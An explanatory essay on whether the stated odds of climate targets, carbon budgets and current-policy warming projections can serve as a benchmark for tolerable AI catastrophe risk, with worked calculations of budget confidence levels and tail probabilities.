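# Climate targets with stated odds as a benchmark for tolerating AI catastrophe

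## Why climate targets are offered as a benchmark for AI risk

Climate targets are limits on global warming set by governments, and scientists estimate the odds of staying within them. For instance, researchers calculate how much carbon dioxide (CO2) the world can still emit while keeping a 67 percent chance of staying below 2°C. Some people take such odds as evidence of how much catastrophic risk societies accept, and use them as a benchmark for how much risk developers of artificial intelligence (AI) should be allowed to take.

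Policymakers treat carbon budgets with a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below 2°C as serious policy, although these leave a one in three chance of failure. People who propose AI regulation often want far better odds. *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a plan from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would require developers of powerful systems to quantify the risk of major harm. The plan is modelled on the American nuclear industry, where, according to the institute, a plant may run only if experts accept a study that puts the annual risk of meltdown below one in a million. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gave a stricter figure in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on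 AI*, Russell said that the extinction risk humanity would accept is closer to one in 100 million per year. Climate targets are offered as a benchmark to question why AI should be held to one in a million when policymakers accept a one in three chance of failure on climate.

The question matters because the odds that many AI researchers give for catastrophe are much closer to the climate figure than to the nuclear one. In September 2026 a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then learned that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent or sometimes far higher. A 10 percent chance is far too high by the nuclear standard, but it can look almost moderate next to a one in three chance of missing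 2°C.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same contrast. They think the engineering standards are sound and the climate odds are too loose. Climate Code Red's *Betting against worst-case climate scenarios is risky business* (2023) asks why anyone accepts carbon budgets with success rates of 50 to 66 percent when civil engineers generally work to failure odds between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million. The *Carbon Budget Briefing Note* from Australia's ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes makes a similar point about a stricter budget with an 83 percent chance of success. It compares the remaining 17 percent chance of failure with the one in 100,000 risk of bad side effects that makes many people hesitate over a vaccine, and with air travel, where a one in a million risk of a crash at Heathrow would still mean roughly one crash every four years. The mismatch alone does not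 show which standard is wrong, and the two numbers may measure different things.

### Warming, budgets and the language of odds

Warming means the rise in the long-term global average surface temperature above its 1850–1900 average. That period stands in for pre-industrial conditions because it is the earliest with sufficiently complete global observations, according to *Climate Change 2021* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), a summary for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Since the measure is a long-term average, a single year above 1.5°C does not breach a 1.5°C limit.

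A carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that the world can still emit, from a stated date, while keeping a stated chance of staying below a warming limit, such as the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C or 2°C. The glossary in IPCC's *Annex I* describes it as the maximum emissions that would limit warming "to a given level with a given probability". Scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate will respond to emissions, or how much warming other gases such as methane will add, so the size of the budget depends on the probability chosen (Our World in Data, *How much CO2 can the world emit*). Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* gives 130 billion tonnes of CO2 for a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C, but only 30 billion tonnes for an 83 percent chance, which is less than the roughly 42 billion tonnes the world emitted in 2025.

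A probability distribution for warming can be pictured as 100 equally plausible versions of the climate, all receiving the same emissions, ordered from least to most warming. A percentile marks a position in this order. Half of the versions warm less than the 50th percentile, or median, and only five warm more than the 95th. An emissions budget with a 67 percent chance of staying below 2°C keeps 67 versions under that limit, but doesn't restrict how far the other 33 exceed it. The 68th may pass 2°C only slightly while the 99th passes it by a degree or more, and the budget's stated odds would be the same if the 99th passed it by three degrees. The last few versions form the tail, the improbable and severe end of the distribution.

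The IPCC reports many of its results as ranges cut from distributions like this one. Allan and colleagues put warming in 2011–2020 at 1.09°C, with a range of 0.95 to 1.20°C that has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. For other results they use a fixed vocabulary:

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
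| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The terms overlap. An outcome with a 96 percent chance is both "extremely likely" and "likely", so a reader told that a policy is "likely" to keep warming below 2°C learns only that the chance of failure is at most about one in three. The lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers both one in 200 and one in a billion, although most of the standards that engineers argue over lie between those two.

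The word "confidence" has two meanings that are regularly confused. The IPCC uses "high confidence" to rate the evidence and how well experts agree on it, without attaching a percentage. The confidence level of a climate target or carbon budget is the chance it was designed to give of staying below a warming limit.

### Four probabilities under one name

People who use climate odds as a benchmark for AI tend to run together four probabilities.

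- The confidence level of the target, for example 67 percent.
- The chance of missing the limit, which is whatever remains, here 33 percent. It is also known as the exceedance probability.
- The chance of extreme warming, which means warming far beyond the limit. It depends on what the world in fact emits, so the target alone cannot supply it.
- The chance of catastrophe, which depends on how societies, harvests and ecosystems fare at each level of warming.

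The IPCC defines a "1.5°C pathway", as reproduced in TIB's *IPCC Glossary* (2026), as one with a chance between one in two and two in three that warming either stays below 1.5°C or returns there by around 2100. A world that passes the limit for some decades and then cools, which climate scientists call overshoot, can therefore count as a success and be left out of the stated chance of missing the limit.

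"Catastrophe" also needs a definition, because the probability of a global catastrophe cannot be used as the probability of an existential one, or vice versa. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity or badly damages civilisation. An existential catastrophe means extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

An invented example shows how far apart the four can lie. Suppose governments adopt a budget with a 67 percent chance of staying below 2°C, and the world keeps to it. Suppose that even so, one of the 100 versions of the climate warms by more than 4°C. Let catastrophe mean the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and suppose that its chance is one in 50 if warming passes 4°C and one in 10,000 if it does not. The overall chance of catastrophe is then

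0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0003.

| Quantity | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Confidence level | 67%, or 2 in 3 |
| Chance of missing 2°C | 33%, or 1 in 3 |
| Chance of passing 4°C | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300 |

Someone who concluded that the governments of this imaginary world accept a one in three chance of catastrophe would overstate that chance by a factor of about 1,100. About a third of the catastrophe risk comes from outside the tail, because the small chance of disaster at lower warming applies to 99 of the 100 versions.

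The error can also run in the other direction. Suppose the official target stays at 67 percent, but the world exceeds its carbon budget, the chance of passing 4°C rises to one in ten, and catastrophe follows in half of those cases. The chance of catastrophe is then about one in 20, even though the target has not changed. The same confidence level is therefore compatible with both a remote and an alarming risk of catastrophe, and telling them apart requires examining the steps between the target and catastrophe. AI researchers who speak of 10 or 20 percent are talking about catastrophe itself, so their figures should be compared with the last row of the table.

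### Risk tolerance, stated and revealed

The benchmark argument also needs the concept of risk tolerance, the highest probability of a harm of given severity that a decision maker will allow. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer to express it as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would express it as the probability of a described scenario, for example "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

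A probability means little unless the severity of the outcome is also stated. A 33 percent chance of passing 2°C covers both passing it by a tenth of a degree and passing it by two degrees. Multiplying probability by severity can also hide important differences. A one in ten chance of 1,000 deaths and a one in a million chance of 100 million deaths both come to 100 expected deaths, but a society might reasonably fear the second more. Risk analysts have terms for part of this difference. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, a single person's annual probability of death, from societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people.

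The period a probability covers matters just as much. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong that collects engineering failure standards as upper limits for AI, includes an American design target for bridges equivalent to about one failure in 4,300 over a bridge's life. Over 75 years of service, that is roughly one in 320,000 per year. Comparing the annual figure for bridges with a 75-year figure for another technology would make bridges look about 75 times safer, relative to that technology, than they are, and the opposite mismatch would make them look about 75 times more dangerous.

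A body's stated tolerance is the risk it says it will allow, and its revealed tolerance is the risk its conduct leaves in place. RealClimate's *Everyone is talking about emissions budgets* treats the probabilities in a budget table as options from which society can choose how much risk of overshooting a temperature it is willing to take, so picking 67 percent amounts to stating a tolerance. To find a revealed tolerance, one would instead ask how much warming could follow from current policies, meaning only the measures that governments already have in place. The two tolerances can differ widely for the same government.

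AI developers have mostly not said how much risk they will tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they tend to act on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one company's framework for leaving the acceptable level of risk implicit in such thresholds. Campos and colleagues conclude that developers define their tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards they choose. There is a good case for inferring tolerance from conduct, since promises are easy to make and a company or government that tolerated less risk than its actions imply could be expected to act differently.

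People disagree about whether the industry could act differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that industry leaders including Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have mentioned a p(doom), or probability of AI catastrophe, of about 10 to 25 percent and carried on developing AI. This could suggest that they accept such odds. But Russell testified that the chief executive of Google DeepMind had described a race that the companies could not pull out of. If the leaders believe that stepping back would not lower the risk, their decision to continue does not show how much risk they would choose.

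The inference is also weaker when people don't know about the risk. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, observed that people's acceptance of a risk is inseparable from their perception of it. If voters or ministers have never heard that a policy leaves, say, a 5 percent chance of extreme warming, their support for the policy is poor evidence that they accept that chance. The people who make the decisions may also not be the ones who would suffer the harm, in which case their conduct is evidence of their own tolerance at most.

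The same conduct can also be interpreted in contradictory ways. Stéphane Chatonsky, an investor in AI companies, argues in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (2026) that societies are taking climate change seriously as a civilisation-scale risk, and cites the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars as proof. The benchmark argument treats the same decades of policy as proof of how much danger societies will tolerate. These interpretations cannot both be the whole story, and the emissions record alone does not decide between them. Even a secure finding about what people tolerate would not establish what they ought to tolerate. *The Economics of p(doom)* addresses that separate question by asking what probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth.

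Reasoning from a carbon budget to a limit for AI therefore takes several steps, in order. The first is to establish how the 50 or 67 percent is calculated. The second is to estimate the chance of extreme warming on the path the world is actually following, and convert it into a chance of catastrophe under a stated definition. The third is to ask whether anyone accepted that chance, and who. The fourth is to compare it with estimates and limits for AI that cover the same severity and period. The last is to test whether the two dangers are similar enough for a tolerance of one to apply to the other.

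## Calculating a carbon budget for a chosen chance of success

Scientists can calculate carbon budgets because the long-term warming from CO2 is nearly proportional to the total amount people have emitted. A tonne emitted in 1950 and a tonne emitted in 2026 add about the same warming, so a limit on warming can be converted into a limit on total emissions. The conversion rate is the transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions (TCRE), the warming caused by each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. The median estimate is 0.45°C, but the true rate could be well above or below that. The odds attached to most published budgets come from this uncertainty alone.

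*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent and detailed set of carbon budgets. It is part of a series that updates the IPCC's main climate figures every year using the IPCC's methods.

### From a temperature limit to a number of tonnes

The calculation starts with the limit and takes away all the warming that future CO2 will not cause. Dividing the remainder by TCRE gives a number of tonnes, and two subtractions then bring that number up to date:

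budget = (limit − warming so far − future warming from other gases and aerosols − zero emissions commitment) ÷ TCRE − recent emissions − feedbacks

Warming so far means human-caused warming, averaged over the latest ten years. Forster and colleagues estimate it at 1.24°C for 2016–2025.

Other gases, such as methane and nitrous oxide, will add to the warming. Aerosols, the fine particles in smoke and exhaust fumes, mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which offsets part of the warming that greenhouse gases have already caused. When countries burn less coal and oil, the particles soon wash out of the air and this cooling is lost, which leaves a smaller budget for CO2.

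The zero emissions commitment is the further warming that past CO2 emissions will cause after emissions stop. The oceans would keep absorbing CO2, which cools the planet, while the surface would keep warming in response to the CO2 that remains in the air. These effects roughly cancel, so the central estimate is zero and the median budget does not change, although the true value could plausibly be 0.3°C higher or lower.

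The formula subtracts recent emissions because its warming figure is a ten-year average centred on the start of 2021. Dividing by TCRE gives the tonnes available from that date, and the world has since emitted five years' worth of carbon dioxide. The feedback term accounts for processes that the rest of the formula leaves out, such as carbon released by thawing permafrost.

For a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C, Forster and colleagues expect other gases and aerosols to add 0.10°C. The first part of the sum is then

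(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10) ÷ 0.45 = 0.16 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.36,

or about 360 billion tonnes from the start of 2021. The world emitted 213 billion tonnes over the next five years, and feedbacks take up another 7 billion. That leaves about 140 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. The published figure is 130 billion, and rounding in the inputs probably explains the difference.

The budget depends on 0.16°C of remaining room. An error of 0.01°C in any of the temperatures changes the budget by 22 billion tonnes, about half a year of emissions. This is why estimates for 1.5°C vary so much. The 50 percent budget was also 130 billion tonnes a year earlier, even though the world had since emitted another 42 billion. According to Climate Change Tracker, human-induced warming had risen less than scientists expected, and the revision almost cancelled out the year's emissions.

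Other teams get different budgets. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists a 50 percent budget of 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, nearly a third more than Forster and colleagues estimate, and 1,055 billion for 2°C, very close to their 1,050 billion. In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* gave 150 billion for 1.5°C. A difference of a few tens of billions of tonnes is a large share of the 1.5°C budget but a very small share of the 2°C budget, so the 2°C budgets are better to reason from.

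A budget can also run out before or after warming reaches the limit. At 2025 emission rates, the world would use up the 130 billion tonnes early in 2029, while Forster and colleagues expect human-induced warming to reach 1.5°C around 2030. They attribute the difference to the zero emissions commitment and the changing effects of other gases.

### What extra confidence costs

To get a budget with better odds, scientists keep the formula and replace the median TCRE with a higher value. A 67 percent budget uses a value that has a 67 percent chance of being at least as high as the true TCRE, in which case warming stays within the limit. The table gives Forster and colleagues' budgets from the start of 2026 for seven confidence levels, in billions of tonnes of CO2.

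| Limit | 10% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 480 | 340 | 210 | 130 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 1.7°C | 1,210 | 930 | 650 | 500 | 390 | 300 | 250 |
| 2°C | 2,300 | 1,800 | 1,310 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 | 600 |

If emissions stay at 42 billion tonnes a year, the 50 percent budget for 2°C lasts 25 years. Raising the chance of success from 50 to 67 percent cuts the budget by 190 billion tonnes, or about 4.5 years of emissions. Raising it from 67 to 90 percent cuts another 260 billion tonnes, or about six years, and leaves a budget that lasts a little over 14 years. Between 50 and 90 percent, each extra percentage point shortens the budget by about three months of emissions on average. The calculation doesn't favor 67 percent over other odds, and a government that would accept only a one in ten chance of failure could use the last column instead.

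The world has already used up the carbon budgets that offered the best odds of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The 90 percent budget of 10 billion tonnes covered less than three months of emissions and was gone by the spring of 2026. The 83 percent budget ran out later the same year. The Global Carbon Project projects total CO2 emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, which would leave about 37 billion of the 67 percent budget, less than another year's worth. Continued emissions rule out the highest confidence levels first, so a government that delays choosing one has fewer options.

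### How far past 2°C the remaining third goes

The figures below show how far past 2°C warming might go in the one in three cases where a 67 percent budget fails, considering only the uncertainty in TCRE. Forster and colleagues do not publish these figures, which come from rearranging their table.

The median budget for 2°C is 1,050 billion tonnes. Adding back the 220 billion for recent emissions and feedbacks gives 1,270 billion, and at the median TCRE that amount of CO2 causes 0.57°C of warming. This is how much warming a 2°C limit allows from CO2 after the start of 2021, which implies that other gases and aerosols account for about 0.19°C, more than in the 1.5°C case.

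For the 67 percent budget, the same 0.57°C corresponds to 860 + 220 = 1,080 billion tonnes, which implies a TCRE of 0.57 ÷ 1.08, or about 0.53°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. For the 90 percent budget, it corresponds to 820 billion tonnes, which implies about 0.70°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. The rows for 1.5°C and 1.7°C give nearly the same two values, which suggests that the method recovers the rates used to make the table.

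If the world emits exactly 860 billion tonnes and then stops, peak warming will be the sum of 1.24°C, 0.19°C from other gases and aerosols, and 1.08 times whatever TCRE turns out to be.

| Chance that TCRE is higher than this | TCRE (°C per 1,000 billion tonnes) | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.45 | 1.9°C |
| 1 in 3 | 0.53 | 2.0°C |
| 1 in 6 | 0.63 | 2.1°C |
| 1 in 10 | 0.70 | 2.2°C |

There is a one in ten chance of exceeding about 2.2°C. The table gives no figures for smaller chances, but its higher percentiles lie close to a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.19°C. If that pattern continues at higher temperatures, the chance of exceeding about 2.4°C is one in 100.

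If TCRE is the only unknown, the one in three chance of failure is mostly a chance of exceeding the target by 0.1 or 0.2°C. Forgoing the six years of emissions that separate the 67 and 90 percent budgets only lowers the warming that has a one in ten chance of being exceeded from 2.2 to 2.0°C. A government that chose the 67 percent budget would be accepting a somewhat warmer world in the bad cases.

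### What the quoted odds leave out

All of this holds only if TCRE is the sole source of uncertainty, as the table's percentages assume. Forster and colleagues note that the percentages exclude long-term committed warming and uncertainty about how the climate responds to other emissions.

The assumptions about other gases are the most optimistic part of the calculation. The budgets assume that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane emissions by about half, nitrous oxide by about a fifth and sulphur dioxide, the main source of cooling aerosols, by about four fifths. These cuts are typical of scenarios in which the world also reaches net-zero CO2 emissions. Depending on the actual cuts, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which corresponds to about 0.09°C of warming at the median TCRE. If other gases add that much more warming than assumed, a world that emits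 860 billion tonnes of CO2 has only about an even chance of staying below 2°C. If they add that much less, its chance is about 80 percent. The stated 67 percent chance therefore depends partly on emissions from agriculture and gas leaks, which a limit on CO2 does not control.

The zero emissions commitment could be positive or negative, so allowing for it hardly changes the median budget. But it widens the range of possible warming, which makes high confidence harder to reach. As a rough calculation, suppose the commitment follows a bell curve centred on zero and is independent of TCRE. A world that emits 860 billion tonnes then has about a 59 percent chance of staying below 2°C if the range of 0.3°C either way covers two thirds of the possibilities, and about a 62 percent chance if it covers nine tenths. Allowing for the commitment also raises the level of warming that has a one in ten chance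 of being exceeded, from 2.2°C to between 2.3 and 2.4°C.

Scientists are also unsure how much humans have already warmed the planet. Forster and colleagues estimate 1.24°C, with a likely range of 1.0 to 1.5°C. Warming at the upper end would leave no room under a 1.5°C limit. The formula also includes a median of only 7 billion tonnes for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost, which is less than a fifth of one year's emissions. The odds don't account for the possibility that these feedbacks turn out much larger.

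Forster and colleagues report that some budgets for low limits at high confidence become negative once these uncertainties are included. A negative budget means that the world is already committed to passing the limit, even if CO2 emissions stopped at once. To get back below it, people would have to remove more CO2 from the air than they emit. The calculation assumes that removing a tonne cools the planet about as much as emitting one warms it. This is probably true of small amounts, but in some models it holds less well for large ones, so a bigger overshoot would be harder to reverse than calculated.

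The 67 percent budget is therefore less safe than its label implies. The same uncertainties affect the comparison with engineering standards, such as the one-in-a-million standard that the Future of Life Institute borrows from nuclear power. Suppose all CO2 emissions had ended at the start of 2026, and other gases added only the 0.10°C that the 1.5°C budget allows for. Under the same rough assumptions about TCRE and the zero emissions commitment, the chance of eventually passing 2°C would still have been between one in 30 and one in 700. No carbon budget could have lowered that chance to one in a million, because much of the uncertainty concerns CO2 already in the air. The fact that policymakers never chose such odds for 2°C is therefore only weak evidence that they would have rejected them.

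The odds stated for a carbon budget also go out of date. The IPCC estimated that, from the start of 2020, the world could emit 500 billion tonnes of CO2 and have a 50 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The equivalent budget from the start of 2026 is 130 billion tonnes. Emissions account for only about 250 billion tonnes of the 370 billion tonne drop. A new estimate of how much warming aerosols have offset accounts for about another 100 billion, and higher recent temperatures account for most of the rest.

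Suppose that in 2020 governments had adopted the budget of 500 billion tonnes, which gave even odds of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The world emitted half of that by the end of 2025, so 250 billion would be left. In the table by Forster and colleagues, that amount falls between the 17 and 33 percent columns for 1.5°C, so the plan would now have less than a one in three chance of success, even though emissions had stayed within the budget. The odds for 2°C have fallen less. The IPCC's budget for a 67 percent chance was 1,150 billion tonnes from 2020, and the 900 billion that would remain now gives a chance of roughly 63 percent.

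### The odds for complete emissions pathways

A carbon budget calculation varies total CO2 emissions and holds other quantities fixed. The IPCC's Working Group III, which assesses ways of limiting climate change, used a fuller method in its part of the Sixth Assessment. It collected modelled pathways, each describing how emissions of CO2, methane and other gases might develop until 2100, and estimated the warming from 1,202 of them with climate emulators. An emulator is a simplified climate model fast enough to run the same pathway many times, each time with a different plausible climate response. A pathway's chance of staying below 2°C is the share of its runs that do.

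The working group sorted the pathways into eight categories according to these chances. Two of them correspond to the targets that governments usually discuss.

- C1 pathways have a better than 50 percent chance of warming below 1.5°C in 2100, and at most a 67 percent chance of reaching or passing 1.5°C earlier in the century. Their label is "limit warming to 1.5°C (>50%) with no or limited overshoot", where limited means by up to about 0.1°C and for up to several decades.
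- C3 pathways have a better than 67 percent chance of staying below 2°C throughout the century. The category leaves out pathways that already qualify for the stricter C1 or for C2, in which warming returns to 1.5°C after a larger overshoot.

The next table gives the chance that peak warming stays below each of three levels. It also includes C4, whose pathways have a better than 50 percent chance of staying below 2°C throughout the century but do not qualify for a stricter category. Each figure is the median for the category, and the range in brackets covers most of the variation between pathways and between emulators.

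| Category | Pathways | Below 1.5°C | Below 2°C | Below 3°C | CO2 from 2020 to net zero (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 97 | 38% (33–58) | 90% (86–97) | 100% (99–100) | 510 |
| C3 | 311 | 20% (13–41) | 76% (68–91) | 99% (98–100) | 890 |
| C4 | 159 | 11% (7–22) | 59% (50–77) | 98% (95–99) | 1,210 |

The C1 label is misleading. A typical pathway labelled "1.5°C (>50%)" has only a 38 percent chance of never passing 1.5°C, because the 50 percent refers to the chance of being below 1.5°C at the end of the century, after some of the warming has reversed. The same pathway has a 90 percent chance of staying below 2°C, so a government that aims for C1 also gets far better odds of staying below 2°C than one that aims for C3.

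A typical C3 pathway has a one in four chance of passing 2°C, slightly better than its label requires. But it emits 890 billion tonnes, 260 billion less than the IPCC's 67 percent budget for the same starting date. If TCRE were the only unknown, emitting that much less should raise the odds of success to about 85 percent, but the emulators put them at 76 percent. The gap probably comes from the newer aerosol estimates and the wider range of uncertainties in the emulators.

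The gap is far larger in the tail. The 860 billion tonne budget would lead to 3°C through TCRE alone only if TCRE were about 1.5°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, more than three times the median. The bell curve that fits the budget table gives this a chance of less than one in a million. In the emulators, the chance of passing 3°C is about one in 100 for a typical C3 pathway, and ranges from close to zero to about one in 50 across the category. The emulator figure is higher because it also reflects variation in how strongly the climate responds to all the other gases and aerosols, and in how much CO2 the land and oceans absorb. The pathways are therefore a better source for the chance of severe warming under a 67 percent target, since a calculation based on the budget table makes it look negligible.

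Relaxing the target from C3 to C4 raises the chance of severe warming proportionally more than the chance of passing 2°C. The chance of passing 2°C rises from 24 to 41 percent, an increase of about 70 percent, while the chance of passing 3°C roughly doubles, from 1 to 2 percent. The doubling is approximate because the working group rounds to whole percentages, so a reported 99 percent chance of staying below 3°C could mean a chance of passing it anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 percent.

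These odds also apply only if the world follows the pathway. The IPCC describes its pathways as projections, not predictions or forecasts. In the median C1 pathway, yearly greenhouse gas emissions fall to the equivalent of 31 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2030, 43 percent below their 2019 level. Forster and colleagues put actual emissions in 2024 at 56.8 billion tonnes. The climate publication Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable". The 38 percent chance of avoiding one therefore no longer applies.

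C3 is less outdated. The working group divided it into pathways in which strong action starts in 2020 and pathways in which countries only carry out their existing pledges until 2030. In the delayed pathways, emissions are still 52 billion tonnes in 2030, and the typical chance of staying below 2°C is 73 percent, compared with 78 percent for early action. Keeping that 73 percent chance requires emissions to fall by more than two fifths during the 2030s. Current policies do not provide for such a fall, and the chance of extreme warming under them has to be estimated separately.

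## Estimating the chance of extreme warming under current policies

If governments kept their current climate policies and added no new ones, the world would probably be 2.6 or 2.7°C warmer by 2100. The chance of passing 2°C would be about 92 percent, and of passing 3°C about 20 percent. The chance of passing 4°C is probably near 1 percent, although that figure is extrapolated. These odds are a starting point for estimating how much climate risk societies leave in place.

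### How analysts turn policies into odds

Analysts first estimate each country's future emissions from its laws, subsidies and targets, then add up the national totals. *Emissions Pathways*, by Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies, does this for four scenarios, some based on current policies and others on pledges.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes the best-known estimate in its yearly Emissions Gap Report. According to Carbon Brief, the 2025 edition defined current policies as those that countries had adopted by November 2024, plus the rollbacks that the United States had announced by September 2025. UNEP projected the effect of these policies to 2035, then assumed "a continuation of similar efforts" by governments for the remaining 65 years to 2100.

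UNEP then feeds the emissions into FaIR, a climate emulator that the IPCC also used for its pathways, along with MAGICC. Both emulators have adjustable numbers that control how strongly the planet responds to extra heat, how fast the oceans absorb it, how much CO2 stays in the air, and so on. Modellers try a very large number of combinations, discard those that fail to reproduce the warming observed so far, and select among the rest so that the spread matches the IPCC's assessment of quantities such as climate sensitivity. The IPCC's last assessment used 600 combinations in MAGICC and 2,237 in FaIR.

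The estimated chance of staying below a given temperature is the share of runs that stay below it. The method works well for the middle of the distribution, but estimates for the tail are based on few runs. In MAGICC, a 1 percent chance is six runs out of 600. The tail also depends on the IPCC's judgement about climate sensitivity, so running an emulator cannot test whether that judgement is right.

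### Why the headlines say 2.6, 2.7 and 2.8°C

Three figures for warming under current policies appeared in the autumn of 2026. UNEP's *Limiting Overshoot*, published in September, cites estimates with a median of around 2.6°C by 2100, according to ESG Today's *Goal to Limit Climate Change to 1.5°C Out of Reach*. UNEP's 2026 gap report followed in October, and Rogelj (2026), who contributed to it, summarised its result as warming "kept below 2.8°C by 2100". In November, Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gave 2.7°C, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C.

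UNEP's two figures differ because they are different percentiles. The headline figure in UNEP's gap reports is the warming that the world has a 66 percent chance of staying below, which is higher than the median. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also had a headline figure of 2.8°C, and Carbon Brief confirms that this was the 66 percent figure. The median in that edition was 2.6°C, according to Skeptical Science's *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming* (2025), a repost of an article by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather. Rogelj attaches no probability to the 2026 figure. But the report's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), uses a 66 percent chance for peak warming in its other scenarios, so the 2.8°C is almost certainly a 66 percent figure too.

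| Publication | Warming by 2100 | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP gap report, November 2025 | 2.8°C | 66% chance of staying below |
| The same report | 2.6°C | Median |
| *Limiting Overshoot*, September 2026 | 2.6°C | Median |
| UNEP gap report, October 2026 | 2.8°C | Almost certainly 66% chance of staying below |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7°C | Central estimate |

Climate Action Tracker's figure of 2.7°C is a central estimate, so it should be compared with UNEP's 2.6°C, which is only 0.1°C lower. The tracker's estimate was also 2.7°C from 2021 to 2024, then dipped to 2.6°C in 2025. It attributes the return to 2.7°C mostly to updated historical data and refined projections, and to a lesser extent to major policy changes.

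The median warming under current policies is 2.6°C, but the same figure appears in projections that assume countries carry out their pledges. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) cites it from the 2026 gap report, and Climate Action Tracker gives it for a world that meets its 2030 and 2035 targets. UNEP's two figures refer to different percentiles, so their match does not mean that the pledges make no difference.

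UNEP's gap report uses Climate Action Tracker's 2025 data, according to the tracker, so the close agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Other groups get similar results. Hausfather reviewed five years of studies in *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century* and found a median of 2.7°C, with 90% of the central estimates between 2.3 and 3.0°C. His later article lists estimates from 2025 that range from 2.4 to 2.9°C. Much of that range comes from two International Energy Agency (IEA) scenarios, which reach 2.5°C and 2.9°C because they differ in which policies count as current.

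### The odds of passing each level

UNEP's 2025 gap report put the chance of staying below 2°C under current policies at 8 percent, and below 3°C at 80 percent. The 2026 headline was the same, so the newer odds are probably close to these. The table also includes the warming levels UNEP gives for a 50 and a 66 percent chance, and 3.3°C, the upper end of a UNEP range quoted in Madras Wanderer's *The depressing news on the Climate* (2025). The lower end of that range is the median, so the upper end is most likely the 90 percent level, which UNEP also charts.

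| Warming in this century | Chance of passing it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | Close to 100% | UNEP |
| 2.0°C | 92% | UNEP |
| 2.6°C | 50% | UNEP |
| 2.8°C | 34% | UNEP |
| 3.0°C | 20% | UNEP |
| 3.3°C | 10% | UNEP, probable reading |
| 3.5°C | About 5% | Extrapolation |
| 4.0°C | About 1% | Extrapolation |

The last two rows come from fitting a curve to the others. The published points lie close to a lognormal distribution (similar to a bell curve, but with a longer upper tail) with a median of 2.6°C and a spread of 0.18 on the logarithmic scale. Under this distribution, the chance of passing 4°C is about 0.8 percent. Other plausible curves through the same points give 0.5 to 1.5 percent. The figure for 3.5°C has some independent support. For a scenario with similar emissions, Allan and colleagues reported a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 3.5°C for the last two decades of the century, which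 leaves about a 5 percent chance of exceeding 3.5°C. Hausfather writes that warming under current policies could reach 4°C "if we roll 6s on the proverbial climate dice".

A typical IPCC pathway designed for a 67 percent chance of staying below 2°C has about a 1 percent chance of passing 3°C. Under current policies, the chance of passing 3°C is roughly 20 times higher, while the chance of passing 2°C is only about four times higher, at 92 percent rather than 24 percent.

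These odds can also change a lot in a year. The 2024 gap report gave a 66 percent chance of staying below 3.1°C, so the chance of passing 3.0°C must have been above 34 percent. In the next edition it was 20 percent. UNEP attributed a third of the 0.3°C fall in the headline estimate to changes in method. A benchmark for AI built on the 2024 odds would have allowed nearly twice the risk of one built a year later, and part of that difference would not have reflected how much risk people tolerate.

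The odds cover the whole century, so they also don't show when the warming would arrive. UNEP put the chance of passing 2°C by 2050 at 21 to 33 percent across its scenarios, so on current policies most of the 92 percent chance falls after 2050.

### Climate sensitivity and its upper end

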